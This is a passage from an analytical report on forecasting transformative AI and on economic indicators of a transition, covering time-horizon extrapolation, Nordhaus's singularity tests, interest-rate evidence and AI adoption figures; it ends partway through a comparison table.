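Because the horizon grows exponentially, a 120-fold difference in the horizon required moves the date by little more than two years. The shape of the trend can matter as much. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in mid-2029. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI could do tasks of any length at least half the time.

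The AI Futures Project used horizons to forecast the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project first estimated the horizon such a system would have and the effective compute needed to reach it. It then simulated spending, chips and research to estimate the date when developers would have that much effective compute.

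Its forecasters now say this approach has "huge weaknesses". They do not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend upwards. In their 2026 update they gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that programmers at AI companies already worked twice as fast with AI. He assumed that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make work 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from mid-2026, giving a date of spring 2028.

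The starting figure is much less certain than this makes it seem. Kokotajlo put the lowest plausible value at roughly 1.04 times normal speed, based on a METR study that he and METR thought was biased downwards. Starting there would take about 45 months and move the date to 2030. The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds the agreement somewhat encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, which also share one simulation of effective compute.

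These forecasts also assume that no government or company keeps development slower than is technically feasible. Their dates may be too late if AI is already speeding up its own development, as a METR study of Anthropic suggested in November 2026.

People who know the evidence well can still make forecasts that differ by decades. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated how long it would be before AI could automate 99 percent of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. They were all forecasting the same event, so a shared definition would not settle their disagreement about when it would happen.

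### Multiplying the steps

Some sceptics think that forecasts based on compute ignore most of what has to happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten necessary steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% |
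| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by wars | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. The forecasters admit that any framework that multiplies this many is "almost fated" to produce a low answer. Even if every step had a 90 percent chance, the result would be only 35 percent.

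A low total is correct if each step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Both conditions are hard to meet, because people tend to overlook other routes to the same result and to underestimate how much one success raises the chance of the next. If algorithms could learn any job faster than a person, for instance, engineers would have a lot of help designing robots and chips. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance but always succeed or fail together, their joint probability is 50 percent, and treating them as independent would make it 25.

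Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about both problems and believed they had avoided them. They adjusted some figures, for example by assuming that factories and power stations would be built much faster if AGI was on its way. But their total depends heavily on the probability of cheap running costs, which rests on an estimate that is probably too high. They thought a brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. They allowed for AI needing far more or far less than a brain, but still centred their range on this number. Raising the probability of cheap running costs from 16 to 80 percent would raise the total to only 2 percent. To reach 10 percent, the ten steps would need to average about 79 percent each.

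Davidson also considered a version of his 2021 model in which researchers must complete several steps. This version makes AGI much less likely in the early decades, but after enough time it gives about the same probability as the simple version, because it treats the number of remaining steps as uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that all ten steps were still ahead in 2023. Much of the difference between the forecasts therefore comes from whether a forecaster claims to know which steps remain.

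Their definition is also unusually demanding. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it at scale by 2043. An Automated Coder in 2028 would meet almost none of these conditions. Someone who expects robots, factories and governments to change slowly enough could accept the AI Futures Project's date for that system and still think Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right about 2043.

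## Which measurements would show that a transition is under way?

Extrapolating compute or time horizons gives forecasters a date for a transition, but little idea of what the economy would look like as that date approached. Some economists instead work out which statistics a transition would have to change, then check whether those statistics have changed. As with recessions, some indicators should change before the transition (leading), some during it (coincident) and some only afterwards (lagging).

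Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed the best-known set of tests. He defines an economic singularity as progress in information technology and AI crossing some boundary, after which growth rises rapidly as improvements cascade through the economy. In a draft with the same title, Nordhaus (2017) puts the boundary at growth of 20 percent a year.

### Why cheap computing might not matter

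Nordhaus notes that the cost of computing has fallen by about half every year since 1940, yet economic growth has not sharply accelerated, because the economy "does not run on bits alone". People need food, and factories need labour, energy and materials. Whether better computers can speed up the whole economy depends on how easily they can replace those other inputs.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily firms replace labour with capital. If the cost of labour rises by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms raise the ratio of capital to labour they use by σ percent. As information capital gets cheaper, firms spend a growing share of their money on it if σ is above 1 and a shrinking share if σ is below 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly also limit how much the others can add to output.

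In Nordhaus's model, all technical progress makes capital more productive. Output grows at the rate:

g_Y = α(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)g_L

Here g_A is the growth of capital's productivity, g_K the growth of the capital stock and g_L the growth of the labour force. Capital's share of income is α. If σ is below 1, α falls towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve. If σ is exactly 1, α stays constant and so, in the long run, does growth. If σ is above 1, α approaches 1, labour drops out, and the equation becomes:

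g_Y = g_A + s·Y/K − δ

Output per unit of capital rises every year because the machines keep improving. People reinvest part of that output in more machines, so growth rises without limit even though the machines improve at a constant rate.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Workers end up with a tiny share of a huge total income, but their wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80.

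The 70-year figure depends heavily on σ. In a model with constant σ, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. For capital's share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, that ratio must rise sixfold. The table shows how much effective capital per worker would have to grow, and how long this would take at 13 percent a year, which is roughly the growth if machines improve by 10 percent a year and their number per worker rises by 3 percent.

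| σ | Growth needed in effective capital per worker | Years at 13% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 360 million-fold | 161 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 73 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 29 |

A modest error in σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, moves the model's date by decades. Nordhaus reviewed the evidence and found that σ is too close to 1 to be reliably distinguished from it. This makes any date from the model hard to defend, for optimists and sceptics alike.

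### Six tests and two weak passes

Nordhaus turned the model into six tests and applied them to the United States. The findings here come from the 2017 draft.

| What should happen before a singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ is above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
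| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It has, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Gains that official statistics miss appear as faster productivity growth in industries that use information technology | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

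Nordhaus used the last test to examine a common complaint, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian, that statisticians fail to count much of what Silicon Valley produces. He agreed that they undercount some products, such as mobile phones. But if firms were buying computers and software much better than the statistics show, they should be getting more output from their measured inputs, and he could not find this pattern across industries.

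He also checked whether consumers might speed up growth by moving their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending moved slightly away from those goods, with an effect on growth of about minus 0.1 percent a year. In his model, even a strong shift towards them could not cause a singularity, because growth would rise only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector.

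Both positive results are weak. Nordhaus projected that capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take twenty years, if it kept rising at its recent pace, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He thought housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share. Intellectual property was growing as a share of capital, but the share of computers and similar equipment had recently been shrinking.

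These extrapolations assume that the old pace continues, which would not hold in a singularity. They are good evidence that no singularity was visible in 2015, but much weaker evidence that none will come before 2100.

According to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the six tests in the original version included falling prices for capital goods and accelerating wages. Both failed, since prices outside computing were falling slowly and wage growth was slowing. Nordhaus later replaced them with tests of substitution and mismeasurement, and the 2021 article keeps the revised list. The overall result hardly changed. *Failed Singularity Model*, an early response on the blog Overcoming Bias, counted four of the original six predictions as rejected, while the revised set has three negative results and one ambiguous one. Dropping the wage test was sensible, because economists'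 models of automation disagree about whether wages would rise at all.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which reaches runaway growth from different assumptions, suggests a deeper problem with the substitution test. In its model, a machine can replace a person completely within any one task, but different tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant. Capital and labour can therefore look like poor substitutes in today's data. As firms accumulate data and their machines improve, replacement within tasks eventually outweighs the complementarity between them. If something like this is right, σ could stay at or below 1 until the transition was well advanced, and a negative result on Nordhaus's most important test would be falsely reassuring.

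### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus hoped the results of his tests would be regularly updated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* comes closest, with monthly updates on 12 US indicators. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped substitution and mismeasurement because nobody produces regular, reliable figures for them.

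It dropped the capital-output ratio because the ratio could rise or fall. If machines produce more each year, an economy running on machines needs less capital per unit of output. Nordhaus's own equation has output per unit of capital rising, so his prediction of a rising capital-output ratio holds only if one measures capital in efficiency units, with a machine that is twice as productive counting as two. His negative result on this test should therefore count for little.

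The lab added total output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. This last measure is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with the owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making the product, and the machines that make it, with no paid human work anywhere. The lab calculates this share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest.

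These were the readings in the update of 1 July 2026:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; both network-adjusted capital shares; total energy consumption |

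The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of transformation. In an earlier edition, which the lab called the Takeoff Tracker, the interest-rate reading was neutral and the other eleven readings were the same as in the later edition.

Six of the 12 indicators point towards transformation and none points away. How strong this evidence is depends on how the lab assigns the labels. For each series, researchers fit a straight-line trend with random fluctuations to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate what the series would have done if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent one-year average above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

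If every trend had gone flat, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would reach "mild" or better by chance. Six did, which is well above that, though several of the six measure closely related things. But any series that kept rising as it had before 2010 will also score highly, and the lab's notes describe both strong readings as continuing their historical upward trends. The lab chose this method because it considers a persistent trend to be some evidence in itself. That is fair for judging whether the economy has been drifting towards capital for decades, but the method is poor at detecting an onset, because a trend that began before 1997 cannot show that something started in the 2020s.

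The share of information equipment also calls for caution, because it has only recovered to its level in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and no transformation followed then. The network-adjusted share for electronics is harder to dismiss. Electronics would be a likely place for machines to begin building machines without people, and the share there is flat or slightly falling.

### What interest rates should do

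These series record what has already happened. Asset prices depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle change years earlier. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People generally prefer to spread their consumption over time. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save today and might well borrow. Someone who expects everyone to be dead in a decade has no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise, so the test works without knowing whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. The standard formula, in its simplest form, is:

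r = ρ + m + γg

The real interest rate is r = ρ + m + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Chow and his co-authors use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31 percent.

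Nobody is certain of 30 percent growth, so the realistic effect on bond yields is much smaller than it would be under certainty. Suppose investors think that, with probability p, humanity will within h years be either extinct or so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. A bond that pays in h years then loses a fraction p of its value, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/h.

| Probability of either outcome before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
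|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The bond-yield test is good at ruling out that investors think a transition is likely soon. It cannot detect whether they see a one-in-twenty chance, because changes in government borrowing can easily move yields by half a point, which is enough to hide the effect of so small a chance.

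Economists had disputed whether growth and real interest rates are linked in practice, partly because they had to guess what inflation people expected. Chow and his co-authors avoided this guess by using inflation-linked bonds. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates over 10, 15 and 20 years went with faster growth over the same periods. They found similar results using professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. They used long-term rates because over a few years the relationship reverses, as high rates slow the economy. The four-country data cover at most a few decades and the periods overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive. Also, no country in the data grew at anything like 30 percent a year.

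The paper grew out of a forum post in which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

Markets could be wrong for a long time. An investor who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays only once other investors agree, and holding it until then costs money. An investor who expects extinction can't profit once it happens. But few professional investors would ignore a large, predictable rise in rates for decades, so low rates were at least modest evidence about what informed people believed.

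A different objection, from *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) on the blog Marginal Revolution, is that the theory treats growth as more of today's goods, when growth can also mean goods that nobody can buy today. If money in 2045 could buy an extra fifty years of healthy life, a sensible person might save more now, and rates would fall. Chow and his co-authors consider models with new goods, but the objection makes the direction of the effect less certain than the simple formula implies.

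### Yields that fell

Recent evidence also puts in doubt which way bond yields would move. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts that good news about AI should push them up.

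Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates from the same years. They also checked that no three releases accounted for the pattern. To separate good news from bad, they checked whether the expected date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, had moved closer or further away. Almost all of the decline came around releases that brought the date closer.

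Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty such releases would have taken about 1.5 points off expected growth if the effects had lasted, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. That is hard to believe, and they discuss several other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards shareholders, leaving the households that buy safe bonds worse off. The newly rich might save more. Or investors might expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

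*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, separated models that anyone can download from those that companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi report that, in this follow-up, yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. This split would make sense if investors care about who will receive the gains as well as how large they will be, but it does not prove that they do.

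Investors are evidently reacting to AI, but the interest-rate test has become much harder to interpret. Falling yields no longer show that investors expect little from AI, and rising yields could have ordinary causes. Only a lasting rise in real rates of several percentage points would be strong evidence that investors expected a transition. The ten-year rate in Stanford's July update was elevated but still within its historical range.

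### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a criterion that uses only world output. He calls a transition slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and one that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. Even Christiano's slow transition would therefore be very fast by past standards, since world output took about 19 years to double after 2000. His four-year doubling is also close to Nordhaus's boundary of 20 percent annual growth, at which an economy doubles every 3.8 years.

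Suppose world output grew 3 percent in one year and its growth rate then doubled annually, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 percent. Output would grow 2.18-fold over the four years starting with the 6 percent year, completing a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling. If the growth rate instead jumped straight from 3 to 100 percent, the one-year doubling would come first.

The criterion is useful because both sides can agree on it beforehand and it depends on no theory of how AI works. But it sorts transitions by speed and was not meant to date their start. Someone who took the end of the first four-year doubling as the onset would recognise the new era only after output had doubled. In the example above, output grows 48 percent in the final year of that doubling, so people would notice the change without the statistic.

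World output can also mislead by rising when no transition is under way. Building data centres adds to measured output straight away, whether or not AI ever makes anyone more productive. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that the economist Jason Furman thinks AI construction and rising share prices have clearly supported demand, but that he considers the evidence that AI has raised productivity early and debatable.

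### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI transforms the economy by improving itself, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it, well before they appear in national statistics. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an index of how far AI has automated its own research, and proposes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress as the test.

Automation and pace are different things. If AI did part of a research project instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole project would speed up by:

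speed-up = 1 / (1 − automated share)

Automating a quarter of the work would make research only a third faster. Doubling the speed requires automating half, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating nine tenths. These must be shares of the time that holds a project up, so a company could automate most of its programming and gain little if its researchers were mainly waiting for computers to finish experiments.

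Estimates by the economist Ben Jones and his co-authors suggest that AI could raise research output much more in some fields than in others. EconoTimes reports that if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. By the formula above, a 15-fold gain means about 93 percent of the work is open to automation, and a three- or fourfold gain means 67 to 75 percent. AI research would probably be among the first fields to speed up, and a doubling there could happen alongside a much smaller change in medicine.

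Whether a doubling of the pace lasts depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up research. Suppose that AI now does all the research, and that its research ability is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. Each further doubling of its ability then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer, because good ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. A company's pace could therefore double when AI first took over the work and then slow again, which is why Anthropic is right to ask for a sustained doubling.

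Some evidence suggests that AI progress is getting more expensive. A chart by Seb Krier, as EconoTimes describes it, shows gains on an index of AI capability falling from 6.58 points per billion dollars of AI spending in 2024 to 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026, so each point cost nearly nine times as much. One would expect the cost per point to rise if companies were buying steady progress with rapidly rising budgets, and to fall if AI had made research much cheaper. But much of the new spending probably went on serving customers, and a point near the top of the index may represent more progress than one lower down, so the chart is weak evidence about r.

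The direct evidence on pace is conflicting. METR's study of Anthropic and Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up for programmers both suggest that AI is already accelerating its own development, but Naam's data from inside OpenAI point to much slower gains in real research. Naam's evidence bears more directly on research, which is the work that matters here, than Kokotajlo's figure, which is one forecaster's judgement.

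Nearly all of these figures are based on what AI companies record about themselves. Anthropic's index is self-reported, and so are the OpenAI data that Naam relies on. The companies know far more than anyone outside, but they choose what counts as research, how to score it and which results to publish. A company raising money has a reason to make its progress look fast, while one facing new regulation might want it to look slow. An outside check would need to time the same research tasks with and without AI every year.

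### Doing tasks and running firms

Firms still have to use the technology before faster research can transform the economy. According to EconoTimes, Alex Imas and his co-authors distinguish two capability thresholds. AI crosses the first when it becomes competent at individual tasks, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Wages and prices then change gradually, and people and machines divide the work differently, but industries keep much the same structure. AI crosses the second when agents can coordinate with one another well enough to change how firms grow. Imas and his co-authors argue that employment, wages and market concentration could then change abruptly.

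The history of factory electrification makes this distinction plausible, since owners gained far more by reorganising their factories than by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The comparison is imperfect because factory owners took decades to reorganise, whereas Imas and his co-authors expect a sudden change once coordination is good enough.

Their argument also implies a gap in the other tests, because wages and productivity would change slowly and smoothly between the two thresholds even if the second were close. The statistics most likely to reveal the second threshold are ones that neither Nordhaus nor Stanford tracks, such as output per employee at the fastest-growing new firms and the share of sales that goes to the largest firms. Both already vary widely for other reasons, so an observer would have to look for firms expanding many times over without hiring.

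### Which indicators should move first

Putting the indicators in order depends on the path a transition takes. If it begins with AI research and spreads through investment to the rest of the economy, the order should be roughly this:

| Timing | Indicator | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Pace of AI research | Evidence conflicts and is mostly self-reported |
| Leading | Long-term real interest rates | Elevated, within the historical range |
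| Leading | Electricity generation and information capital | Slightly to clearly raised, partly from old trends |
| Coincident | Output per employee and market share of the largest firms | Not in either set of tests |
| Coincident | Capital's share of income, and of each dollar spent on electronics | Rising in the whole economy, flat or falling in electronics |
| Lagging | Growth of output and productivity | Near historical averages |
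| Lagging | Four-year doubling of world output | Far off |

The leading indicators are the most likely to give false alarms, since a speculative boom would raise investment and electricity use just as a real transition would. The lagging indicators rarely give false alarms but come too late to be a warning. Capital's share of each dollar spent on electronics may be the best compromise. Investor enthusiasm alone cannot raise it, and it should rise while electronics is still a small part of the economy, before total output responds. It can also rise for other reasons, such as chip makers charging higher prices during a shortage, so a rise would be stronger evidence of a transition if firms were also producing more electronics with fewer hours of work.

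## Where does AI stand when measured against earlier technologies?

Productivity figures do not yet clearly show a transition to AI, but they did not show the transitions to electric motors or computers in their first decades either, so it may be fairer to compare AI with those technologies in their early years. That comparison depends on AI also being a general-purpose technology, and economists have tried to work out whether anyone can recognise one before it changes the economy.

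### Tests that do not wait for hindsight

Early attempts to identify general-purpose technologies (GPTs) from patents worked poorly. As Petralia recounts in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (2017), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested electrical patents from the 1920s and rejected the idea that electricity was a GPT. Electricity is a standard example of a GPT, so the fault was probably in their test. It relied on how often later patents cited earlier ones, and citations take about a decade to become informative.

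Petralia used three measures that are available sooner: how fast patents in a technology grow, how many other fields mention it, and how many other fields its own patents also belong to. Electrical patents grew from about 2 percent of American patents in 1860 to nearly 10 percent in 1930, and electricity passed on all three measures. He chose the measures knowing that electricity ought to pass, so the result shows that they can work but is not independent evidence about electricity. He developed the method further in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*.

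*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied similar tests to AI. It compared four ways of identifying AI patents among those granted in the United States between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | AI patents | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI keywords in the patent's text | 67,187 | Accelerating |
| Codes and keywords from the World Intellectual Property Organization | 158,652 | Accelerating |
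| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | Slowing |
| The US patent office's machine-learning classifier | 595,047 | Slowing |

To measure how widely other fields used these patents, they calculated:

generality = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of citations from field j, excluding citations from a patent's own field. Generality is 0 if every citation comes from one field and 0.75 if four fields cite the patents equally.

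All four sets of patents had the features of a general-purpose technology, but to different degrees. The keyword set, which was the smallest, had them most clearly. This may partly reflect the choice of keywords, which lean towards deep learning, the part of AI that was booming. Other technologies that economists had proposed as general-purpose gave similar results, so the patents support treating AI as one candidate among several.

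Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, used research papers, which appear sooner than patents. They took more than 130,000 computer science papers from a public archive and used software that finds clusters of related words to identify about 15,000 on deep learning. Deep learning passed their three tests:

- Its share of papers rose from 3 percent before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards.
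- It became more common in virtually every branch of computer science.
- In most branches, it made up a larger share of the most-cited papers than of all papers.

However, deep learning spreading from image recognition to robotics is very different from it spreading to farming or retail. A research fashion could also pass all three tests, since citations measure attention as well as usefulness. The results show that deep learning was changing computer science, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the economy.

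Job advertisements cover many more industries. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, searched about 200 million American advertisements from 2010 to 2019 for skills in 21 emerging technologies. For each technology, they measured how evenly the jobs were spread across industries, the number and share that were research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread.

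By 2019, machine learning had more research jobs than any other technology on the list, and they were the most evenly spread across industries. When all jobs were counted, it ranked fifth for evenness, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and a method of organising software. Many machine learning job advertisements also asked for skills in data science, data mining and related fields, so Goldfarb and his co-authors concluded that the whole cluster was the likely general-purpose technology.

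This is the best of the early tests because it covers firms that use a technology as well as those that invent it. The measures also helped predict patenting five years later. But they only rank technologies, and one of the 21 would have ranked first even if none were general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues had no threshold for classifying a technology as general-purpose, because their data did not include the early years of an established case such as electricity.

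They also point out that machine learning would not have looked widespread in 2010, two years before AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. By 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, the test did identify machine learning. Researchers can therefore recognise a general-purpose technology fairly early, but perhaps only after the crucial breakthrough.

### Where AI begins and ends

In *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) object that AI is a mixture of fields "without precise boundaries". Developers can build it into almost any other technology, which makes it hard to measure how far it has spread. An electric motor in a factory is easy to identify, but it is less clear whether a camera that sharpens faces or a spreadsheet that suggests formulas counts as AI.

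Counts of AI patents depend heavily on the method used to identify them. Hötte and colleagues used four methods and found 735,565 American patents in total, but only 1.36 percent, about 10,000, appeared in all four sets of results. Two of the methods suggest that AI invention was taking off, and the other two that it was levelling off. Leusin and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for 36 keywords and found 42,971 AI inventions worldwide between 1974 and 2018, fewer than the smallest of the four American counts.

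The objection is strong against any precise date or growth rate for AI as a whole. It is weaker against the claim that AI is general-purpose, because all four of Hötte and colleagues' sets had the features expected of such a technology. One response is to measure something narrower, such as generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The drawback is that the measured era will probably start later, because older uses of machine learning no longer count.

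### Firms, workers and hours

Figures for AI adoption in the United States range from about 6 percent to 45 percent, depending on what the survey counts. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) provides the figures below for firms and most of those for workers. The figures for hours and daily use come from an article in The Economist that Mint also published in early 2026.

| What the survey counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
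|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (October 2025) |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17% (November 2025) | 24% (October 2026) |
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | 33% (mid-2024) | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Working-age adults using generative AI every day | – | About 13% |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 5.7% (mid-2025) |

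Both sets of figures for firms come from the same Census Bureau survey, which changed its question in November 2025. The new wording includes uses such as marketing and accounting, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 percent in a month. If the two series are joined, adoption rises by about 20 percentage points in three years, but roughly a third of that rise came from the new question. If the old wording would still capture 10 firms for every 17 that the new one does, about 14 percent of firms would have answered yes to it in October 2026.

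Workers' use is higher than firms' adoption partly because the survey of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain, though large employers have far more workers. Workers can also use AI even if their employer hasn't adopted it. Surveys of workers vary somewhat too. Jon Hartley and his colleagues found that 36 percent used generative AI at the end of 2025, while the tracker by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found 41 percent in November.

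The figures for hours are the most useful for judging AI's effect on output, and they are much lower. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, as does a programmer who works with one all day. In mid-2025, workers used generative AI in about 6 percent of working hours. That figure has probably risen since, because the share of workers using it has continued to rise. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also concludes that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

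### When does AI reach one percent?

Jovanovic and Rousseau dated the start of the electrical and computing eras to when each technology reached one percent diffusion in the median sector. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for AI, and the adoption figures above are national averages. The dates below are therefore this report's own rough calculations.

The share of firms using AI grew from 3.7 to 10 percent in 25 months. If it had grown at the same proportional rate before that, it would have passed 1 percent around the start of 2021. The median sector probably passed 1 percent later, because heavy use in a few industries, such as software, raises the average.

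| Use in the median sector, compared with the national average | Date it reaches 1% |
|---|---|
| The same | Start of 2021 |
| Half | Mid-2022 |
| A quarter | Late 2023 |
| A tenth | October 2025 |

By this measure the AI era has almost certainly begun. But the threshold is easy to meet, because a firm counts in full even if AI does very little of its work. Electricity had to supply one percent of the median industry's power, so its threshold measured how much work it did.

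The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours that involve it. If that share rose in a straight line from zero when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 4.1 percent two years later, it passed 1 percent in mid-2023. That date may be somewhat early, because the figure is a national average and people still do much of the work in those hours themselves.

Jovanovic and Rousseau dated the computing era by computing's share of capital. According to Esposito and Zhang, private investment in American AI was $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025. American businesses own capital worth very roughly $30 trillion, 1 percent of which is $300 billion. If all the money had bought lasting equipment and software, AI would have reached 1 percent of the national stock during 2025. This date is biased early because some of the money paid for salaries and rent, and biased late because the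 figures cover only money raised by AI companies, not what large technology firms spend on data centres from their own profits.

Most firms rent AI instead of owning it. A hotel chain that pays for chatbot subscriptions, for example, owns no AI capital, and the data centre that runs the chatbot belongs to a technology company in another sector. If firms continue to rent, AI could spread through the whole economy without ever reaching 1 percent of the median sector's capital.

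Counting what firms spend on AI would avoid this problem. Suppose employers pay $25 a month for each of the 45 percent of workers who use generative AI. That comes to $135 a year for each worker in the economy, or 0.2 percent of average pay, which is about $68,000. If this spending doubled every year from mid-2026, it would reach 1 percent of pay in late 2028. The price and growth rate are assumptions, and firms that build AI into their own products may spend far more.

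| What has to reach 1% | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI, national average | Start of 2021 |
| Working hours involving generative AI | Mid-2023 |
| AI as a share of all business capital | 2025 |
| Spending on AI as a share of pay | Late 2028 |
| AI as a share of capital in the median sector | Not yet, and perhaps never |

The AI era would therefore have begun in about 2023 under the version of the rule that Jovanovic and Rousseau used for electricity, but would not yet have begun under the version they used for computing. People who agree on every figure could still disagree about the start. The hours measure is probably the better guide, because it does not depend on who owns the machines.

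### Four technologies on one clock

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies at the same age. They identify up to three milestones for each technology and count years from its first usable product.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and Pearl Street, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | – |
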